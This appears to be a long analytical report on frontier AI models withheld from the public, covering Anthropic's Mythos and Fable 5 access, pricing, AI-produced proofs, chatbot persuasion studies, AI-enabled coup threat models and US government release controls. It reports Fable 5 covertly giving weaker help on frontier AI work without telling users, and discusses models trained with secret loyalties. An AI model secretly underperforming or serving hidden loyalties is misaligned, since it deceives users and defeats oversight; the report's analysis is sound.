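Firms outside the group wanted to join it. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) reports that the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive within days to explain how the bank could get access. CP24 (2026) reports that American banks also pushed for access after the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called the banks' chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks. The organisations that Anthropic added in June each had to meet its security requirements. 9to5Mac reports that they included Samsung, but Anthropic declined to publish the full list.

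Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes AI developers' control over access to the best models as a new centre of power in the security industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also depend on developers for that access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

The lobbying is evidence that firms expected access to be valuable, but not that firms with access gained at the expense of those without it. JPMorganChase had the model eight weeks before the firms that got access in June. If it used that time to repair its own software, other banks lost little unless attackers turned to them instead. A security company could gain more directly, by building a product on the model before its competitors could. Axios treated this as a development to watch for, not one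 that had already happened.

Firms that Anthropic turned down soon had another place to apply, because OpenAI announced its own restricted cyber model on 14 April. A second supplier weakens the first one's power over customers. But OpenAI also vets its users, and a small firm or independent researcher could easily fail both companies' checks.

### Price and other terms

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Most of the first users probably didn't pay the full price, because Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in credits. Shared equally among the first 50 or so organisations, that would be nearly $2 million each. If Anthropic's prices were higher than the cost of running the model, the credits cost it less than their face value.

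The price fell within nine weeks. Claude Fable 5, the public version, cost $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Customers paid 40% of the preview price for a slightly stronger model, but still twice the price of Opus 4.8. A company with secure market power would have had less reason to cut its price so soon. But sellers often charge the keenest buyers a high price first and then lower it, so the cut doesn't prove that Anthropic lacked such power.

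Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could detect misuse. Customers complained about the requirement, the cost and how often the model refused legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic responded in September with updated models and a way to monitor use without storing customers' data. Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

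Customers of the public model could evidently get better terms, at least while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and needed to show growing sales. The same pressure could lead a company to loosen safeguards too far.

### Marketing and scarce computing power

Many people suspected from the start that Anthropic had commercial reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes online commenters who wondered whether the model was too expensive to run, or not very good at anything except finding software flaws. Others compared the announcement with OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. The Economist called exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool" and argued that withholding a model also keeps competitors from distilling it, lets the developer ration scarce computing power, and may lead customers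 to switch from independent applications to the developer's own.

Later events rule out the simplest version of the marketing theory, in which Anthropic was hiding a disappointing model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and once it was public anyone could test it. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of general ability, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, in the business newsletter Stratechery, found that Fable 5 made other models feel "small and dumb" and accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified.

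A company can withhold a model that really is dangerous and also benefit from the publicity. Anthropic announced the June expansion a day after it disclosed plans for a stock market listing, and it said at the same time that all customers would get models of this class within weeks. The timing fits a marketing motive, but it also fits a company that had planned both the expansion and the listing for months.

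Anthropic was short of computing power, but that explains only part of what it did. It had recently limited how much customers could use Claude at busy times, and The Economist took the high price of Mythos Preview as a sign that the model was costly to run. But Anthropic could have rationed the model by price alone, without vetting anyone. And when it had enough capacity to sell the model to everybody, it still blocked requests about cybersecurity and biology, which don't take unusual amounts of computing power to answer.

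A chip shortage may explain some of the nine weeks before general release, but not the restrictions that remained afterwards. Anthropic says it spent that time improving the safeguards until they were "robust enough for a general release". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the wait was for safeguards and how much was for chips, because Anthropic could have been working on both at once. Amazon reported a jailbreak three days after the release, which suggests that Anthropic, if anything, ended the wait too early, and this would be odd if the danger had been an excuse for withholding the model.

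The Economist's point about distillation has proved reasonably accurate. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models on an "industrial" scale, and it later released Fable 5 with a filter against distillation. Keeping the model private would have been safer, so fear of copying clearly did not outweigh the value of sales.

The Economist's point about applications is harder to test. Companies use Cursor, a coding tool, partly because they can switch the model behind it. Cursor could not offer a model that Anthropic withheld, so customers who wanted the best one might have moved to Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. The Economist presented this as a forecast and gave no figures for customers who had switched. The model's general release in June removed most of the reason to switch, although a developer could recreate that reason by withholding its next model.

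### Fable 5's undisclosed limits

Anthropic's clearest attempt to withhold help from its rivals came with the general release of Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in a passage of the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some kinds of AI development, without telling the user.

Reports differ on which requests were affected. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, writes of limits on using the model for AI research in general. She quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, who suggested that scientists using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse answers. Anthropic's own wording was much narrower. In the original text, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, the limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning the development of the most capable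 large language models. It gave three examples:

- building the software pipelines for pretraining;
- building the systems that spread a training run across many chips;
- designing chips for machine learning.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limits did not target medical research, but if the filter wrongly flagged a cancer researcher, the researcher would have had no way to find out.

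The low percentages are weak evidence about the effect on competition, because there are so few frontier developers that all of them could fit within 0.1% of Anthropic's customers. The largest developers have strong models of their own to help with this work, so the limits probably mattered more to start-ups, universities and people who build open models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling".

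With other sensitive subjects, Fable 5 handed the request to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Here it would have kept answering while Anthropic altered the user's prompt, steered the model's internal calculations, or applied a small amount of extra training. Anthropic later said, in a statement that Willison (2026) also reproduced, that it hid this safeguard so it could release the model quickly and block fewer innocent requests. It reasoned that users can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower.

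Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, a day after the release, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. According to the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's apps now pass flagged requests to an Opus model and tell the user. Software that connects directly to Fable 5 gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has chosen to fall back to another model.

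Anthropic says in the system card that it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. It adds that its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. As a further reason, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the company did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with American chips.

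These reasons may all be sincere, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's business, so nobody can infer the motive from the restriction itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had moved to OpenAI by September, wrote that the secret limits strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

*Behold Mythos!* objects to the restriction even when it is visible, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. The comparison is fair if Anthropic's concern is competition, but weaker if, as Anthropic believes, a rival's frontier model could endanger the public in a way that a rival word processor could not. Even then, Anthropic should not be the only judge of which of its competitors are dangerous.

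### What unreleased models have produced

Most of what a company gains from using its own best model is hard for outsiders to see, though mathematical results are easier to examine. The best evidence of a gain inside a company is METR's very uncertain estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the proof as a dense 166-page manuscript. On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds more results from its unreleased model. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 results, and Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI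 release* counts more than 350 findings. The last number may be lower because several manuscripts can deal with the same problem.

One of the manuscripts contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying that the result had already spared him some technical difficulties, though he was not sure anyone understood the proof.

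Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, but the announcement did not specify a version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

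| Result | How far others had verified it by late November | What was still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed it was correct | A version that people can learn from |
| The October manuscripts (OpenAI) | Many came with Lean proofs | Checks on the rest; OpenAI had corrected or withdrawn some papers, and warned of possible errors in results without Lean proofs |
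| Special case of the Hodge conjecture (OpenAI) | Not yet verified, according to 72news.ru | A completed check and a clearer explanation |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers, which found every step valid | A readable proof, and formal acceptance by mathematicians |

A Lean check shows that the proof's steps lead to the theorem stated in the code. People still have to confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. On 21 November, two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis, but their endorsement does not cover the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). The code is 17 million lines long. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million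 for a solution, will consider awarding the prize only after at least two years have passed since a proof appeared in a suitable publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept it.

None of this is worth much money directly, and OpenAI gave its results away. The companies mostly get publicity. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* calls the proofs an unusual form of marketing and reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the most famous problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. The publicity did not obviously help Anthropic's shares. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that they were falling towards their $83 offer price on the morning of the Riemann announcement, their second day of trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any financial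 motive.

Mathematicians outside the companies worry more that they may now have to compete with models they cannot use. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on a Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI announced its own. He suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, but the company denies this. OpenAI has since set up an advisory group of mathematicians, but the group has no say in how fast the company pursues new results. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London fears that the growing influence of AI companies will make science more unequal.

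So far Buckmaster and his colleagues have lost credit but no income. In drug design or materials science, a company with a similar head start could patent what its model found and charge everyone else to use it. This remains a prediction, because the mathematical results don't show that the models are equally good at work that requires experiments.

### Howard's and Konwinski's arguments for wide access

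Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, predicted much of this dispute before anyone had built a model like Mythos. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues against proposals to license the development of powerful models. He reasons that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, so a government that wants to guarantee safety must keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service.

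But the people inside the companies would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one faster than anyone else. Howard expects this advantage to grow with each generation, until the companies are more powerful than governments. He expects that everyone who wanted power would then try to steal a model, train one or take over a company that had one. He thinks society would be safer if everybody had the full model, because most people would use it to create things or protect themselves. He argues that governments should regulate dangerous uses of models but not their development.

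Events have supported the first half of this argument, since developers now keep their least restricted models for themselves and selected partners and use them to build new ones. The second half depends on defenders being able to use open models at least as well as attackers can, and the slow repair of open-source software in 2026 is a reason to doubt that. Howard also argued that only using a model can cause harm, not developing it. That distinction is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

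During the dispute over Fable 5, Howard proposed that the company with the best model must not use it for frontier AI research, but that everyone else may. He wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance". That does not follow, because the second-best company could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier and put that company in the lead. The rule would still make it harder for any one company to stay ahead, and that may be a good enough reason to want it.

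Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, takes the dangers of AI more seriously than many advocates of openness do. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects that researchers increasingly need permission from a few companies to work with the best models, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". He thinks the hidden limits on Fable 5 were a symptom, and the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make.

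Konwinski also argues that AI needs outsiders who can challenge assumptions and find mistakes, as they did in making medicine and aviation safer. He compares the present with the early internet, which telephone and computer companies might have controlled if particular people had not chosen to keep its protocols open. The comparison is limited, because anyone could adopt those protocols at little cost, while Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He therefore wants a "research commons", funded by public and charitable money, where leading scientists could work on advanced AI without joining a private company.

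### Replies to the case for wide access

Each customer who pays for Fable 5 helps fund the training of Anthropic's next model, so general access can narrow the gap in what people can use while widening the gap in wealth between the leading developers and everyone else. Howard makes a related point about Google, whose services improve with the data that users supply and so attract more users. He is arguing for open weights, and general access would satisfy only a small part of his argument. Still, a firm that can buy the same model as its competitors is better off than one waiting to be invited to use it.

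Another reply is that a company loses sales by withholding a model, so it has good reason not to do it for long. Mythos gives this some support, since Anthropic sold a public version after nine weeks. However, the cost of withholding depends on what else the company could do with its chips. One researcher suggested to Field and colleagues that computing used for research is worth about ten times its price. If that is right, and customers would pay much less than that for it, the company does better by keeping the chips for its own research. Selling to a few partners also recovers part of the lost revenue. Axios describes selective access as "the best of both worlds" for the companies, which can keep hacking tools from criminals and still charge for them.

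The most serious reply is that even if anyone could download a frontier model's weights, few people own enough chips to run the model at scale. Most users would have to rent them, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which were all among Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview. Publishing the weights would still let cloud companies compete to offer the same model, which should bring its price closer to the cost of running it, and the developer could no longer refuse a customer or secretly weaken the answers. But the companies with the most chips could run more copies of the model than anyone else and use them to build a better one.

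In 2023 Howard thought an outsider could get around this by spending about $100 million to train a comparable model. Konwinski puts the cost in the billions, which suggests that far fewer organisations could do so now. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to ideas the companies had overlooked. A commons would also have too few chips to meet demand, so someone would have to decide which researchers could use them.

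## Elections and political power

Howard feared that companies with exclusive models would become more powerful than governments. That fear combines several claims that need different evidence. A company might use a withheld model to sway voters. A small group might use one to take or keep power, whatever voters think. Even if neither happens, voters may be unable to make sensible choices about a technology whose progress companies hide from them.

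### How well chatbots persuade

Most of the evidence on whether AI can sway voters comes from experiments in which people discuss politics with a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

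A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by nearly 12 points. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, and less persuasive when they appealed to people's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the participant added only about 0.4 points. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

When GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to invent information made it no more convincing, so false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. The errors may simply result from a model producing so many claims.

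David Rand, a senior author of that study, also worked on a Nature study about real candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The researchers found similar effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

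The evidence is mixed on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailored messages clearly persuaded Americans better than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that tailoring adds little, but in their experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

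### Chatbots against expert persuaders

None of this shows that a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this directly, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people discussed a policy by text with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

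| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1, against the AI in the same experiment |

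All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by showing them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

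The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The format also favoured the AI because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared answers. Nobody tested speech or face-to-face conversation.

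In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had previously raised money for the charity. So the AI could influence how people used real money, although the stakes were very low. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

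### From opinions to votes

A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. If 0 means certain support for Trump and 100 certain support for Harris, someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. People switched sides more often on policy. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. But the debaters had picked policies on which they expected to be persuasive, and people may hold such opinions less firmly than their party loyalties.

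Participants in the experiments were also paid for their attention, which campaign audiences rarely are, and nobody argued the other side in the same conversation. Participants in the Nature study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

Most of the change also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants in the policy experiments rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This gives voters limited protection, because a campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before an election.

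A chatbot's effect on an election also depends on how many voters it reaches. As a hypothetical example, suppose a campaign in an electorate of 10 million gets 2% of voters to have a long conversation with its chatbot, and 3% of those people switch sides. Those 6,000 people would change the margin by 12,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. This would decide only a very close election. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or its reach would double the effect, but campaigns differ far more in their reach than in the persuasiveness of their messages.

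### What a withheld model would add

These results help to estimate what a company would gain by using an unreleased model to influence an election. They are not evidence that any company has done so, because the companies' models used in these experiments were already available to customers.

Larger models are probably only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that ten times as much computing in training would add about 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times as much about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. So a company could gain more persuasive power from a secret training method than from a secret model, and it could apply the method to a model it already sells. However, these estimates come from models available by May 2025,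 and a much more capable model might find new ways to persuade.

A withheld model also has no public users, so a company would have to reach voters through a campaign, advertisements or fake accounts. Because hundreds of millions of people talk to public chatbots every week, a company that wanted to change votes would probably do better by altering its public model to favour one side. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 had nothing to do with politics, but they showed that a developer can weaken a public model's answers without telling users. General access does not remove developers' power to influence voters through their models, and may increase it. Open weights would reduce that power, because people could run a copy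 that the developer cannot later change.

A company could still use a withheld model for political work that the experiments did not test, such as managing thousands of fake accounts or breaking into a candidate's email. It can also gain influence by ordinary means, such as campaign donations and lobbying, which don't require a secret model. Forcing it to release every model would not limit those means.

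### If everyone has the same tools

Advocates of caution also see elections as a reason to withhold models, because release gives cheap, skilled persuasion to everyone, including foreign governments and fraudsters. OpenAI worried in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, and today's models are far more capable. The canvassers in the experiments cost £140 an hour each, while one person can run thousands of chatbot conversations at once.

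Withholding the next frontier model would not take existing models away from anyone, and even a small one can be made more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, draft at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model then picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method is somewhat harder to copy than this suggests, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations.

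Persuasion cancels out only if both sides can use it equally, though people who favour release sometimes argue that it is enough for both sides to have it. Suppose one campaign can afford three conversations for every one its opponent can afford, and each conversation is worth one unit of support. The richer campaign leads by two units. If both adopt a model that doubles the value of each conversation, the lead grows to four, so equal access to the model has increased the advantage of money. The opposite could happen if chatbots become so cheap that a small campaign can speak to as many voters as a large one, and Hackenburg and colleagues think grassroots groups might benefit in this way.

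When chatbots argue for opposing sides, their false claims add up even if their effects on a voter's opinion cancel out. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the 2025 study estimated 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. A voter who talks to one such chatbot from each side would hear about 13. In the 2026 experiments, people's suspicion that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard. Omissions are even harder to notice. Rand said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

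Errors may also be more common on one political side. In all three countries in the Nature study, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Whether chatbots leave voters worse informed depends on what they replace. Ordinary campaigning is often selective or false, and some models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders.

Equal access therefore makes it harder for one side to win through better technology, but it can leave everyone with more false information. To justify withholding a model on these grounds, a developer would have to show that it persuades markedly better than models already on sale, which experiments like these could measure before release. If the developer found a large difference, it could offer the model with safeguards against political campaigning, although people could still use it for arguments that don't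 look like a campaign.

### Taking power without voters

A group with a sufficiently capable model might not need to persuade voters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the reasoning in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and enough refusals can stop them. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because military units would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, that check would disappear.

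Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that would make such a coup easier:

- **Loyal replacements.** AI systems take over jobs in an army, a government or a company and obey its leader, even when people in those jobs would have refused.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone who helps to build a model trains it to serve a particular person while it appears to serve its users. The model might then pass this loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
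- **Exclusive access.** A few people control abilities in strategy, hacking or weapons design that nobody else can match. This is most likely if AI takes over AI research and one developer pulls far ahead.

Withholding a model directly worsens the problem of exclusive access. The developer's lead over rivals is only a few months, which is probably not enough for a coup today, but the lead grows if research accelerates. Stix and colleagues fear that such acceleration inside a company could let it accumulate power unnoticed by outsiders, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly.

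Withholding a model has a mixed effect on the risk of secret loyalties. Fewer people can examine a withheld model, so a hidden loyalty may go unnoticed for longer. But ordinary customers might not find it either, especially if it shows only in response to a particular phrase. Auditors who can inspect the training records and the model's internals have a better chance. Release could also put the compromised model into ministries and armies, where its loyalty would matter most.

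The danger that leaders will replace people with loyal AI depends even less on withholding models. An army can only give soldiers' work to a model it has access to, so this danger grows as governments adopt AI. The safeguard is to train models to refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers do. But staff may be able to use a version without such refusals, and a leader could order officials to install it.

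Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers look for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has them alone. Neither measure requires giving everyone access. Publishing the weights would end exclusive access to the model, but whoever had the most chips would still have an advantage.

This argument is about future systems. METR found that even Anthropic's researchers still used models mainly as assistants, and armies still consist mostly of people. The argument's weakest point is probably the step from leading in AI to controlling a country, since a company's leaders would also have to defeat people who already have weapons and legal authority. Its strongest point is that a society would have to prepare before anyone had such a system, because whoever had one might no longer need the people who could object.

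### Deciding about AI in the dark

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks secrecy could do great damage even if nobody inside a company plans a coup. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a new frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown.

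Kokotajlo considers this unsafe because only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He compares them to the Manhattan Project scientists, some of whom worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, then did calculations and concluded that it was safe. He expects equally grave arguments over AGI, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

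Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would be unethical because a small group would hold unprecedented power even if the AI did exactly what it was told. The group would have to settle political questions, such as whether the AI should obey the company or the government when the two disagree. Its members might also be reluctant to give up their power. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear being put on trial for their earlier recklessness and ask the AI how to avoid it.

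He predicts the company would tell the White House. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would then know about the system, but voters and most of Congress would not.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would intensify the race to build AGI, and that the winner would be whoever neglected safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power. The best hope seemed to be for responsible people to build it first. He now thinks that competitors will race about as hard as they can regardless of openness, and that even responsible people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expects the Chinese government to learn about an AGI project whether or not the American public does. He says the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet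 Union. That is slightly too strong, since officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, but most members knew nothing.

The comparison works less well for competition between American companies. One commenter on the essay doubted that these companies spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, competitors could learn which methods work from published test results and researchers' access, and could find it easier to attract investment. Another commenter replied that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. If that is true, secrecy withholds more information from voters than from competitors.

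So far, companies have been more open about their models than Kokotajlo feared. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Model 2 without putting either on general sale, and OpenAI published mathematics produced by a model it had not released. But the companies chose what to reveal and when. Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's study of its progress, and the public first heard about the attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

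Kokotajlo thinks the public should know what the best AI systems can do, and that scientists should be able to study them and challenge the company's safety case. He does not want companies to publish the weights, because terrorists could then download them. Among other measures, he proposes that companies regularly report internal test results to the public. He thinks these measures could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, though he admits that the same small group would still make the decisions.

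One commenter on the essay disputes this last point, arguing that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI will hold all the power, and that by default this will be the developer's leaders. If they tell the president, the president can take over the decision by nationalising the company or applying subtler pressure. If they tell everyone and try to set up a democratic process, the government can seize control of that too. The commenter adds that no one has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity, so even an honest process might produce an almost random result.

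This is a good objection to telling only the president, but Kokotajlo expects that to happen under secrecy anyway. Openness would also inform Congress, courts, journalists and rival politicians, some of whom have the power to resist a president. The commenter is right that knowledge alone gives voters no control. They can vote only every few years, and developers finish several models in that time, so any check between elections would have to come from institutions that can act within months.

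## When a government decides who gets access

Many people who distrust AI companies would rather leave decisions about release to officials whom voters can remove. But those officials can act before voters get a chance to remove them. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models three days after their release.

A government, unlike a company, can bind every developer at once, so the developer most optimistic about safety does not decide for everyone. Its intelligence agencies may also know that a hostile state is preparing an attack or already has a similar model. But most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Officials can also classify their reasons, which leaves voters unable to judge them. And they can block releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

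The US government tried three approaches that summer.

| | Executive order of 2 June | Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided | President Trump | Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Grounds made public | Advanced AI raises new national security concerns | No specific danger at first; Lutnick later mentioned "diversion risks" | No formal grounds, though the press reported some |
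| Appeal | The order creates no rights that a court could enforce | Anthropic could apply for a licence, and a customer sued | Nothing to appeal against, because the government issued no formal order |
| Duration | No end date | 18 days | 13 days |

### Voluntary screening

PBS reports that Trump rejected an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May because he feared it would endanger the US lead over China. The final version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government early access to these models and work with it to choose the "trusted partners"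 who get access next.

Under the order, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe it as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after the partners get access, so a developer could follow it and still withhold a model for a year.

The scheme isn't binding. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. That is weaker than a ban on such licences, which is how Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

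The test also covers only cyber skills. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that hid its reasoning from its developer, would not count as a covered model unless it was also good at hacking. The order is more ambitious on defence. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many such organisations were not among Anthropic's first partners.

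The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That does not justify hiding the procedure, including what happens when a company and the government disagree.

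### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) republished. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

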